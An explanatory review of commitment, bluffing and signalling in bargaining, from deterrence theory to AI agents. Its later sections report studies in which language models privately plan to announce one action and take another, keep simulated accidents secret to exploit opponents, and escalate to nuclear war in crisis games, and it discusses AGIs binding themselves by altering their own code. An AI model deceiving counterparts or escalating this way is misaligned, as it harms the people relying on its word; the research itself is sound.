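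Sunk costs can separate committed agents from bluffers, but they are expensive. Suppose that targets in the bluffing game ignore any threat unless the agent first destroys some of its own money. If it must destroy 10, targets need to call only half of the threats to make bluffing unprofitable, and breakdown falls to 5 percent. If it must destroy slightly more than 40, no uncommitted agent will bluff, and targets can safely pay every threat. But a committed agent then spends more than 40 to collect 40. This is still better than its previous average loss of 26.7, so it would be willing to destroy the money, but it gains nothing from its commitment.

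The sunk cost needed to prove commitment is so high because committed agents and bluffers want the 40 equally. Slantchev explains that sunk costs normally reveal resolve because only a state that values the prize enough will incur them. An irrevocable commitment leaves the prize's value unchanged and only makes a refusal worse for the agent, which loses 60 when a bluffer would lose 20.

Tying hands suits an irrevocable agent much better. Because it will never back down, it can accept any penalty for backing down without ever incurring it. For example, it could deposit a large sum with a third party, which would keep the money if the agent failed to carry out its threat. A bluffer that did the same would risk losing its deposit.

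However, the deposit does not eliminate bluffing in this game. If every target believed every threat, nobody would call a bluff and no bluffer would lose its deposit, so agents would gain by bluffing. Targets therefore have to keep calling some threats. Even when a called bluffer loses almost 60, the breakdown rate is still about 4 percent.

Suppose that carrying out the threat would also cost an uncommitted agent 60. If the penalty for backing down is more than 60, the agent will prefer to carry out the threat, so the deposit has turned it into a committed agent. Targets can now believe every threat that comes with a deposit of this size, and they pay. But all 100 agents can make such threats, including the 90 that were not committed before. A target therefore knows what will happen if it refuses, but not which agents were committed to begin with.

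The target also has to be able to trust the deposit. As with the bet in Schelling's house sale, someone might persuade the third party to release the agent. Still, a target can check whether a bank holds the money more easily than it can check whether anyone at the claimant's firm can stop a process.

### How signalling can cause wars

Fearon's 1997 paper finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war. This can happen in the bluffing game if one target in twenty cannot pay. When all 100 agents have made deposits that force them to carry out their threats, five encounters in 100 end in breakdown, compared with one in 200 if only the ten committed agents made threats. An uncommitted agent still gains from making the deposit, because it collects 40 from nineteen targets in twenty and loses 60 on the other,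 for an average gain of 35.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that penalties for backing down can increase the risk of war both when they are small and when they are large. In its model, a challenger cannot observe how resolved a defender is, and nothing will deter some challengers. If the penalties are too small, unresolved defenders bluff, so challengers sometimes test defenders who signal resolve, and some of those defenders are resolved and fight. If the penalties are large enough to make unresolved defenders fight, challenges that would have ended with the defender backing down end in war. Some penalties avoid both problems because they discourage unresolved defenders from signalling without forcing them to fight. Sunk costs can do the same, and war then occurs only when a resolved defender meets a challenger that nothing will deter.

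A signal can also work because it is dangerous. In his 1995 paper, Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if a less resolved state might not want to send it. Actions that create a real risk of war meet this condition, because resolved states are less afraid of war. A rational state may therefore run such a risk to show that it will fight. This works less well for an agent whose resolve comes only from an irrevocable commitment, because such an agent may fear war as much as a bluffer does.

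In Fearon's models of sunk costs and tied hands, leaders never bluff in equilibrium, and he finds it puzzling that the reasoning behind this result does not seem to hold in every real case. Slantchev offers one explanation. Mobilising troops costs money at once, but it also improves a state's chances of victory, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down. When a model includes both effects, bluffing can occur. Sawada and colleagues find that bluffing can also occur when a state cannot create a large enough penalty for backing down. The bluffing game is one such case.

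States may be reluctant to create penalties for backing down. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that they rarely tie their hands, because a binding commitment could drag them into the wrong war. He thinks they prefer sunk costs, which make a threat more credible but leave them free to back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that automation can make nuclear threats more credible, because a computer does not take into account whether a launch would be irrational unless someone programs it to. But they also explain that Perimeter (or Dead Hand), a Soviet nuclear system often cited as an automatic commitment, kept a person involved. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an official in a bunker. Reiter concludes that Perimeter did not give computers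 the ability to start a nuclear war. An opponent that knows this history has some reason to doubt any claim that a threat is fully automatic, even when the claim is true.

### Signalling in AI competition

Some recent work applies these ideas to competition over AI, but it is mainly about signalling restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what might happen if the United States were about to develop AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks. Rival states might fear that the United States would use this AI to threaten their survival, and might attack first. The private information is whether the United States would threaten them with the AI, and a restrained United States wants to convince its rivals that it would not. In the database example, this would be like the claimant trying to prove that it would never erase the database.

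Patell and Guest identify two problems with such signals. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a state that AI has made much more powerful. An aggressive state could therefore pretend to be restrained and break its promise later. Audience costs may be too small to prevent this, partly because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited. The second, the type shift problem, is that leaders and their aims change, so a signal that is honest today may be misleading in a few years.

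The power shift problem applies to threats as well. A deposit large enough to stop an agent from backing down today might not stop it once it is much richer. The type shift problem applies to ordinary resolve, since a new government may be less willing to fight than the one that made the threat, but not to an irrevocable commitment, which a new government could not undo. So if an opponent could obtain evidence that a commitment was irrevocable, that evidence would stay reliable for longer than evidence of intentions. The closest equivalent in Patell and Guest's paper is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival later.

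Reassurance can fail in much the same way as threats. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups that are unsure of each other's intentions, though it does not specifically address AI. If a reassuring signal requires too little sacrifice, hostile groups copy it, and if it requires too much, nobody sends it. When the sacrifice is moderate, private signals make conflicts less likely to start. But if news of failed attempts can leak, the conflicts that do start may last longer.

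Sawada and colleagues propose a method for signaling resolve. Before a defender knows how resolved it will be in a future dispute, it commits itself to a rule that links its resolve to a visible, costly action. It must then signal as the rule requires, but it remains free to fight or back down. The action no longer has to be expensive enough to deter bluffers, so the smallest visible expense is enough. If the defender is likely to be resolved, the best rule may even require it to spend money only when it is unresolved, so that spending nothing signals resolve. When large penalties for backing down are not available, this method leaves the defender better off and makes war less likely. Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated algorithms could enforce the rule.

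A developer could, for example, program an agent to attach a marker to its threats only when it is committed. The agent would not have to destroy 40 to be believed, and the marker would not turn any bluffers into committed agents. But the target would need to know that the rule existed and that the agent could not override it. Otherwise a bluffer could attach the same marker and claim to follow the same rule.

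## What happens when both sides may be committed?

In the database example, only the claimant had bound itself, so the target could have saved the database by paying. Suppose the target's firm had also installed a program that blocked any payment made under threat and that nobody could remove. The claimant's process would then erase the database at midnight even if each agent had read and fully understood the other's code beforehand. Two incompatible commitments lead to breakdown whether or not anyone is misinformed. Private information still matters because it affects how agents end up with incompatible commitments, and because uncommitted agents can gain by pretending to be committed.

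### Two attempts at once

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, model two negotiators dividing a prize. Each can pay a small cost to try to bind itself to a demand, at the same time as the other. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and a negotiator whose attempt fails has to back down if the other's succeeds. If q is less than 1, both try to bind themselves to demanding the whole prize, and conflict follows whenever both succeed, which happens with probability q². If q is 0.9, 81 percent of negotiations end in conflict.

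Either side may still have reason to try to commit. Suppose q is 0.9, the prize is worth 1, and the two negotiators split it evenly if neither ends up committed. The table shows what one negotiator gets on average, before subtracting the cost of an attempt.

| | Opponent tries to commit | Opponent stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to commit | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| Stays flexible | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Trying is better in both columns. Against an opponent that also tries, a flexible negotiator gets half the prize if the opponent's attempt fails and nothing if it succeeds. A negotiator that tries usually gets the whole prize if the opponent's attempt fails, and it also gets nothing if the attempt succeeds, so the risk of conflict doesn't deter it from trying. In general, trying adds q(1 − q)/2 to a negotiator's payoff if the opponent tries and q/2 if it doesn't. Each side therefore tries whenever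 an attempt costs less than q(1 − q)/2, the smaller amount, which is 0.045 here, although both would be far better off if neither tried.

Binding oneself to half the prize is a weaker defence than it may appear. If the opponent has bound itself to half, a negotiator who stays flexible still gets half and avoids the loss from attempting to commit. But the opponent does better to demand everything from a flexible negotiator.

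If attempts never fail, however, a negotiator that expects its opponent to commit to the whole prize gains nothing by trying, so it can save the cost and give in. Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes: one side takes everything, the other side does, or conflict is highly likely. But when q is 0.99, trying still adds about 0.005, and if the cost is lower than that, 98 percent of negotiations fail. Miettinen and Perea (2010), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, explain that a negotiator is tempted to bet on being the only one to succeed if the opponent's commitment has even a small loophole.

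These results depend on a fixed q. In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) objects that whether a negotiator holds firm should depend on what the other side demands. In his model, each side makes a demand, learns its penalty for backing down, and then chooses whether to back down. A greedier demand leaves the opponent less to gain by conceding, and so more likely to hold firm. This gives both sides a reason to moderate their demands. If penalties can take any value over a wide range and each side observes them with slight errors, disagreement often disappears, and it never occurs when both sides face the same penalty.

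Dutta's optimistic result does not carry over well to irrevocable commitments. He also considers penalties for backing down that are either zero or larger than the whole prize. Disagreement can then occur in equilibrium however likely the large penalty is, and if the large penalty has a probability below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. An agent that either cannot back down or can do so freely fits this version better than it fits the version with intermediate penalties.

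The outcome also depends on how long commitments last. Miettinen and Perea study bargaining in which the two sides take turns making offers and commitments expire after each round. The side about to make an offer then has no reason to commit, and the two agree at once, with an advantage for the side that responds. When commitments last longer but wear off at random, as in *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), the result is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give way first. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) studies credible commitment in the laboratory.

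### Flexible agents that imitate committed ones

A war of attrition can also start when neither side is committed, as long as each thinks the other might be. In the standard model, from Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), two agents are dividing a prize worth 1. Each has some probability of being committed (Abreu and Gul say "irrational"), which means it always demands a fixed share, accepts that share or more, and rejects anything less. An agent that isn't committed is flexible, but it can make the same demand and wait. Delay makes any agreement less valuable, and both sides get nothing if they never agree.

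A flexible agent has little room to compromise in this model. If it offers better terms while its opponent might still be committed, it reveals that it can back down. The opponent can then keep acting committed, and the flexible agent will give in almost at once. Abreu and Gul prove that when both sides can make offers frequently, the order and timing of the offers do not affect the outcome. Their result therefore does not require that either side can issue an ultimatum, unlike the earlier example in which A made B a single demand.

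Suppose that every agent demands 0.6, so that conceding means accepting 0.4. The value of an agreement falls at a rate of 10 percent a day, and one agent in ten is committed. A flexible agent that waits loses 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a day from the delay. If its opponent concedes, it gains 0.2, because it gets 0.6 instead of 0.4. If opponents conceded quickly enough to make waiting clearly worthwhile, no flexible agent would concede, and if they conceded too slowly, every flexible agent would concede at once. In equilibrium, they concede at the rate λ (lambda) that makes waiting and conceding equally good. For a demand a and a discount rate r:

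λ = r(1 − a) / (2a − 1) = 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2 per day

Only flexible agents ever concede, so an agent that is still holding out is more and more likely to be committed. If z is the share of committed agents, the probability that an agent is committed after holding out for t days is z multiplied by e^(λt). It starts at 10 percent, reaches 27 percent after five days and 74 percent after ten, and becomes a certainty at time T:

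T = −ln(z) / λ = 2.303 / 0.2 = 11.5 days

By then, every flexible agent has conceded. Both sides must reach this point at the same time. If one side were known to be committed first, a flexible opponent would concede at that moment. A flexible agent on the first side would foresee this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, to wait for the opponent to concede.

A flexible agent expects only 0.4 of the prize, because conceding at the start is as good as any other plan it might follow. A committed agent does slightly worse, averaging 0.387, because it holds out even after it is clear that its opponent will never concede. Averaged over both kinds of agent, the two sides together expect about 0.797 of the prize, so they lose 0.203. The next table shows each type of pair separately.

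| Pair | Share of pairs | What happens | What would happen if each could see the other's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flexible | 81% | Both hold out until one concedes | They agree at once |
| One committed, one flexible | 18% | The flexible agent holds out, then concedes | The flexible agent concedes at once |
| Both committed | 1% | They never agree | They never agree |

Pairs of committed agents account for a loss of only 0.01, about a twentieth of the total of 0.203. The rest comes from delay, and four-fifths of pairs contain no committed agent. If each agent could see the other's type, and two flexible agents split the prize evenly, the total loss would fall to 0.01. A flexible agent's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 0.49, and a committed agent's from 0.387 to 0.54.

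### Does the loss disappear when committed agents are rare?

Abreu and Gul find that delay and the waste it causes generally vanish as the probability of commitment goes to zero on both sides. In the symmetric example, however, making committed agents rarer barely reduces the loss, because flexible agents hold out for longer before their opponents can be sure they face a committed agent.

| Share of agents committed | Pairs in which both are committed | Day by which flexible agents have conceded | Average loss |
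|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3.5 | 0.341 |
| 10% | 1% | 11.5 | 0.203 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 23.0 | 0.200 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 34.5 | 0.200 |

The loss is always at least 2a − 1, the amount by which the two demands exceed the prize. It persists because the two sides are equally strong, so neither has a reason to give way at the start.

A small difference between the two sides changes this. In the general formula, agent 1 concedes at a rate of

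λ₁ = r₂(1 − a₁) / (a₁ + a₂ − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two demands and r₂ is agent 2's discount rate. Suppose agent 1 demands 0.6, agent 2 demands 0.55, and both discount at 0.1. Agent 1 then concedes at a rate of 0.267 and agent 2 at 0.3. The greedier agent concedes more slowly because its opponent, which would get only 0.4 by giving in, loses less by waiting. But conceding slowly also means that agent 1's reputation for being committed grows more slowly. To catch up, agent 1 must sometimes concede at the very start, so that it looks more likely to be committed if it doesn't.

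As committed agents become rarer, agent 1 has more catching up to do, and the probability that it concedes immediately rises slowly toward 1. That probability is 23 percent when one agent in ten is committed, 54 percent when one in a thousand is, and 78 percent when one in a million is.

If agents can choose which committed type to imitate, they move towards compatible demands, because modest demands have an advantage. When the set of available demands is rich enough and commitment becomes rare at the same rate on both sides, each agent's share approaches its opponent's discount rate divided by the sum of the two discount rates. Equally patient agents therefore get about half each, with almost no delay. Delay vanishes even without a rich set, as long as no pair of available demands makes the two sides concede at exactly the same rate.

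Human negotiators would rarely match that closely. Copies of one AI system might, if their developer gave them the same patience and the same standard demand. They would then be close to the exceptional case in which rarity doesn't help.

### The race to commit first

So far, the share of committed agents has been fixed. If agents can choose whether to commit, making commitments visible gives them more reason to commit. In the symmetric example with visible types, a committed agent would expect 0.54 and a flexible one 0.49. More agents would therefore commit, until one in five was committed and the two payoffs were equal. Four percent of pairs would then be in conflict, up from 1 percent, although the total loss would still be much smaller than with hidden types.

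An agent can do better still by committing before its opponent does and letting the opponent find out. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in the forum post *The Commitment Races problem* that this could draw advanced AI systems into a race to commit. He considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless it worries enough about its reputation. Whichever agent commits first can therefore dictate terms to the other.

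Who is first in this race depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that has already learned about the other side's commitment will adapt to it, so each agent wants to commit before it learns too much. The pressure to commit early also leaves less time to think about whether the commitment is wise. Kokotajlo uses this to answer the objection that capable AI systems would foresee the danger. They might become wise enough to see it only after they have committed.

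His example is of two AGIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. One objects to demands above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource, and B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because A could hope for twice as much as B. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117. Each then regards the other as a bully, and they go to war even though neither asked for more than its own standard allowed.

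Disclosure can solve part of this problem. If only A has committed, they face the same information problem as the two firms did, and good evidence would solve it. If each committed without knowing about the other's commitment, the problem is miscoordination, and disclosure afterward would only explain the war. To prevent it, one side would have to disclose its commitment and the other would have to verify it before making its own. Otherwise the commitments would need to include a provision for a clash, such as a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how the agents bargain that leaves neither worse off.

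Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might be more prone to such conflicts than people. They could make drastic commitments by altering their own code, and others might find these commitments easier to believe. Some systems might also be hard to retaliate against, and concern for reputation might restrain them less. He is not certain that this is a big problem.

### Can a target ignore whether a commitment is real?

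Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI and decision theory, replied that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to apparent commitments. His example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer demands $6. The responder accepts with a probability slightly less than 5/6, so the proposer earns slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to ask for $5. Committing earlier does not help, because the responder's decision depends on the size of the demand and not on when the proposer committed to it.

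The same rule covers larger demands. The target accepts a demand for $8 a little less than 5/8 of the time, and a demand for $9 a little less than 5/9 of the time. It never has to work out whether the other player can back down. If the rule deters every excessive demand, the target never has to refuse one, so it loses nothing by following the rule.

The rule also limits the damage when two agents disagree about fairness. In the example with 100 units, B thinks A should get 50 and A demands 67. Under such a rule, B would accept about three times in four, so about a quarter of these encounters would end in war, whereas two rigid commitments would always end in war.

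However, the figure of 5/6 assumes that a refused player gets nothing. That is true in the ultimatum game, but elsewhere a bluffer can withdraw its demand and ask for something else. If a refused bluffer can still settle for $5, demanding $6 first earns it about $5.83 on average, so bluffing pays. If the target makes sure that a refused bluffer gets only $4, it must still accept the original demand no more than half the time to keep bluffing from paying. The target can ignore whether a commitment is real only if a refused bluffer loses as much as a refused committed agent, or if the target is willing to refuse much more often.

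The rule does worse against agents it cannot deter because they would have made the same commitment whatever the target's policy was. Examples are Abreu and Gul's irrational types and an agent whose developer fixed its demand years ago. If such an agent demands $6, a target that accepts keeps $4, but a target that follows the rule keeps about $3.33 on average, because one encounter in six ends with both sides getting nothing. If the demand is $9, four encounters in nine end that way.

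Whether the rule is worth following therefore depends on how many agents it deters. Suppose every agent would demand $6 from a target that always pays. A target that follows the rule gets $5 from each agent it deters and about $3.33 from each agent with a fixed commitment. It does better than a target that always pays as long as fewer than 60 percent of the agents it meets have fixed commitments.

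Even an agent that responds to incentives may have committed before it knew whom it would meet. It can then respond only to how it expects targets in general to behave, which a single target has little influence over. If half of all targets always pay and the rest follow Yudkowsky's rule, a demand for $6 earns about $5.50 on average, so it is still profitable. To make it unprofitable, the other half would have to accept slightly less than two-thirds of the time, and they would end up in conflict more often.

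Kokotajlo largely accepted Yudkowsky's reasoning about what rational agents would do. He replied that the problem he had described was for agents that consider only the consequences of their actions from now on. An agent following Yudkowsky's rule is different because it sometimes refuses a committed opponent even though refusing at that point leaves it worse off. Kokotajlo worried that the AI systems people build might lack this disposition. Under standard accounts of rationality, an agent should make the best response to what others do. Developers might build a system on that basis, or the system might pick up the idea early in its development. By the time it could adopt a better policy, it might already have made its commitments.

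Another participant in the discussion argued that the rule could fail even among sophisticated agents. An agent that wants to exploit others could reason just as its targets do, and decide never to soften its demands because softening them would weaken its position. Kokotajlo replied that an agent that never gives in to threats cannot be exploited, since nobody profits by threatening it. He agreed, however, that it could still suffer badly if enough others had already committed to punishing refusal. He thought agents find threats less attractive when they expect to meet many opponents that resist, and have the strongest incentive to commit to exploitation when they are confident that others will yield. On balance he expected AGIs to handle such conflicts better than people do, but he still considered the problem one of his top priorities.

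## What do experiments with people and with AI models show?

In Abreu and Gul's model, flexible agents imitate committed ones, and both sides lose by waiting. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested these predictions in the laboratory by mixing human subjects with computer bargainers that stuck to their demands. The subjects imitated the computers, and conflicts lasted longer than the model predicts. The extra delay matters because waiting caused nearly all of the loss in the example with equally matched agents.

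The subjects knew that stubborn bargainers existed, which made their problem easier than the one most real targets face. An agent that meets an unfamiliar opponent has to guess whether committed agents exist, how common they are and what they demand. It isn't obvious which way this uncertainty would change the result. Targets may give in at once if they suspect commitment everywhere, but those that have never heard of committed agents may defy every threat, and flexible opponents would then gain nothing by imitating committed ones and would soon stop.

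### When everyone can see the commitment

Chlaß and Miettinen removed the uncertainty altogether. In their experiment, 288 students in Jena bargained in pairs over 12 euros. The proposer suggested a split, and the responder accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new opponent in each.

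Each student played only one of three versions of the game. The first was an ordinary ultimatum game, in which the responder privately set the lowest offer she would accept. In the second, the responder could first commit to a minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In the third, both sides could commit at the same time, and each then saw what the other had done. Nobody could undo a commitment, because the software blocked any split that violated one.

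If players care only about money, a responder who can commit should demand 10 euros. The proposer would then get 2, which is no worse than failing to agree. When both can commit, the responder should do the same and the proposer should not commit, since he can wait to see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that.

Responders were far less aggressive than this. Their commitments averaged about 6.4 euros in the two versions. Most were close to an even split, and none was for 10 euros. Proposers in the ultimatum game had a similarly strong position, and seven of them claimed 10 euros or more for themselves, 39 times in all. Responders demanded about a third of a euro less when the proposer could also commit. In the last rounds of that version, nearly everyone in both roles committed to 5 or 6 euros.

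The average payoffs give a rough estimate of how often pairs failed, because each failure leaves the pair with 2 euros instead of 12. The table uses the trends that Chlaß and Miettinen fitted to their data.

| Who could commit | Proposer's payoff, last round | Responder's payoff, last round | Implied share of failures, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €5.9 | €3.7 | About 25% |
| Responder only | €5.7 | €5.9 | About 5% |
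| Both | €6.0 | €5.9 | Close to zero |

Students had to learn to do this well. The same trends suggest that around a third of bargains failed in the first round when both sides could commit, though this estimate is rough because it comes from a straight line fitted to all 16 rounds. By the end, responders gained more than 2 euros from the power to commit and proposers lost almost nothing, because the gain came from bargains that would otherwise have failed.

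Responders may have been modest because they expected proposers to punish greed. A proposer who faces a commitment to 9 euros gets 3 by giving in and 2 by refusing, so refusing costs him only 1 euro. If a responder can count on getting 6, demanding 9 is worthwhile only if proposers accept more than two-thirds of the time. People can therefore defy a threat they know is real, out of resentment alone. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities fit their results best. A preference for equal payoffs would not explain why proposers in the ultimatum game were so much greedier than responders who could commit.

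The experiment shows that irrevocable commitments need not cause many conflicts when both sides can see them and share an idea of what is fair. It does not test Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction that both sides will try to claim everything, because that prediction depends on attempts to commit sometimes failing, and in this experiment they always succeeded. It also provides little evidence about agents with different standards of fairness, such as the two AGIs in Kokotajlo's example.

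Two other experiments that Chlaß and Miettinen describe are closer to the choices a developer would face. Chen and colleagues (2024) let responders choose a minimum demand and the penalty they would incur for backing down from it, and showed both to the proposer. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to make backing down pointless. Many responders still chose smaller penalties, which let them back down and accept the penalty. Telling responders about the proposer's own commitment didn't change what they did, so the risk of a clash did not seem to restrain them. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had players bargain through delegates whose incentives the other side could see, and found that the side that sent the delegate benefited. An AI agent that negotiates for a firm is also a delegate, but the other side usually cannot see what it has been built to do.

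### Do language models do what they announce?

Research on AI agents has mostly used language models, the systems behind chatbots, and has examined whether they keep their word when nothing forces them to. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six standard games. Five agents played together for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose what to do. The announcements were free and not binding. The study ran 126 combinations of games and models 20 times each, for a total of about 126,000 decisions.

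How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 acted against its announcement 96.7 percent of the time in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. It did so only 15.3 percent of the time in Weakest Link, in which everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in Weakest Link, but did so 61.9 percent of the time in a game where one player has to make a sacrifice for the whole group. Llama's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 percent across games. So an opponent that knew a model's record in one kind of dispute could badly mispredict its behavior in another.

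Most of the broken announcements followed a private plan to announce one thing and do another. In the games with the highest rates of broken announcements, over 90 percent did. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces the action. Not every false announcement was an attempt to exploit someone. Groups of Llama agents in the Diner's Dilemma regularly announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everybody better off than if they had done what they said.

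When different models played together, they also interpreted announcements differently. A single Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, as though they had promised. GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive one whatever Llama announced. When Llama played with four Claude agents, it earned an average of 0.02 a round while the Claude agents averaged 2.62, and the gap did not close over ten rounds. Claude and GPT-5.2 learned to interpret each other's announcements. Both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round both truthfully announced the expensive one, but their payoffs did not improve.

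None of these games contains a threat, so they are only indirect evidence on the subject. If models treat announcements as cheap talk, as GPT-5.2 and Claude did here, a committed agent that merely announces its commitment should expect them to test it. Bluffers could easily exploit a model that takes announcements at face value. A committed agent that doesn't know which kind of model it faces cannot tell whether the model will believe its announcement.

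In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study of single-round games, the experimenters assigned the announcements instead of letting the models choose them, so that every model had the same opportunities to break one. According to the subtitle, leading models "easily break public promises for self-interest". The design isolates the decision to keep or break a promise, but a model has less reason to keep a promise it did not choose to make.

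Messages can still be useful when they don't bind anyone. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) compares pairs of models that can exchange messages before each round with pairs that cannot. One of its games, Snowdrift, has the same structure as chicken. An agent that holds firm while the other gives way earns 5 points, and the other earns 1. Each earns 3 if both give way and nothing if neither does. A message can help the agents settle who will give way, but a bluffing agent can announce that it will hold firm as easily as one that means it.

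There is also some evidence that AI models can be stubborn without being set up that way. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Akata and others in which GPT-4, a much older model, never cooperated again after an opponent failed to cooperate once. It behaved much like Clifton's unforgiving agent.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is closer to the problem of threats. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

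The models could choose from 30 actions, described to them only in words. Payne scored these actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with 450 marking the first use of tactical nuclear weapons. The models' signals matched their actions about 70 percent of the time overall. Claude and GPT-5.2 matched them in 72 to 75 percent of cases, and Gemini in only half.

Payne breaks Claude's record down by the level of the action it took.

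| Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | Harsher than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

He concludes that Claude built trust when the stakes were low and then went further than it had announced when they were high. If so, Claude was hiding its resolve more often than exaggerating it, as Fearon's states sometimes do. But sorting the turns by action produces part of this pattern automatically. If a model threatens a nuclear strike and then does nothing, the turn counts as a low-level action, so the most serious empty threats can never appear in the bottom row. A target needs to know how many serious threats the model carried out, and the table does not show that.

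In some of the games, players discounted their opponents' threats and suffered for it. In one, GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini as a deadline approached. On turn 18 it signalled an action worth 350 but took one worth 80. Gemini noted the mismatch and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign worth 725. In another game, Claude was close to victory with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then issued a strategic nuclear threat and won.

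In both cases, the winner's past restraint was a poor guide to what it would do next because its situation had changed. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six out of eight when there was one. Its opponents used its behavior on turns when it could safely wait to predict what it would do on a turn when waiting meant defeat. Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios they appeared in.

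Payne's third example is less convincing. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal a real attack, but forecast only a nuclear threat, and the turn ended in all-out war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which is close to what Gemini expected. A feature of the simulation that occasionally replaces an action with a more violent one then turned the warning into war. The same feature raised the 725 in the first example to 1,000.

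These accidents also created private information, because the simulation told only the player whose action it had changed. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. In their written reasoning, the models recognized the value of keeping the accidents secret. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now probably overestimated its willingness to take risks, and planned to exploit this. After another, Claude noted the risk that the accident had exposed its reluctance to escalate deliberately.

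Threats rarely worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which includes alerts and shows of force as well as strikes, and after 18 percent of those that involved at least the use of tactical nuclear weapons. The few successes came when the threatening side had already shown that it would follow through. The models may have believed the other threats and escalated anyway, so the failures do not show that they doubted one another. No model in any game chose even the smallest of the eight concessions available. If an agent will not concede to a threat it believes, better evidence of commitment would not prevent the conflict.

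The design may account for some of this stubbornness. In several scenarios, the instructions said that backing down would lead allies to defect or a regime to fall. They also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini's unpredictable play as that leader partly reflects the assigned role. Payne suggests that training may make concessions harder for models to choose than escalation, or that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Most combinations of scenario and opponent were played only once, which is too few games to distinguish between these explanations.

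The small number of games also weakens his claim that high mutual credibility speeds up conflict. The claim rests mainly on one game that Claude played against itself, which reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2's copies also found each other highly credible, but their game lasted the full 40 turns. They were credible in a different sense, because each copy reliably held back.

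### Does it matter whether the commitment is binding?

The signals in Payne's games and the announcements in Shi and colleagues' experiments were not binding. *When Agents Lie* calls a broken announcement a broken commitment, but a commitment in the sense used here cannot be broken. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) has the same limitation. In its basic game, two models repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing, and each can send a message with its choice, but the messages do not restrict what a model does next.

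*GT-HarmBench* (2026) varies how binding a commitment is described to be. In one set of prompts, the other party has sent a private message about what it intends to do. In another, it has signed a legal agreement that commits it to the action and carries heavy penalties. One version of the second prompt adds that the agreement is subject to independent verification. Comparing the two sets can show whether a model responds differently to a stated intention and a contract. The effect of verification is harder to isolate because the version that mentions it also uses more formal legal language. The model also never verifies anything itself. It is told that the commitment is binding and has to decide whether to believe that, much as the target had to decide whether to believe the claimant's announcement.

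A contract with penalties is also closer to the deposits in the bluffing game than to an irrevocable commitment.

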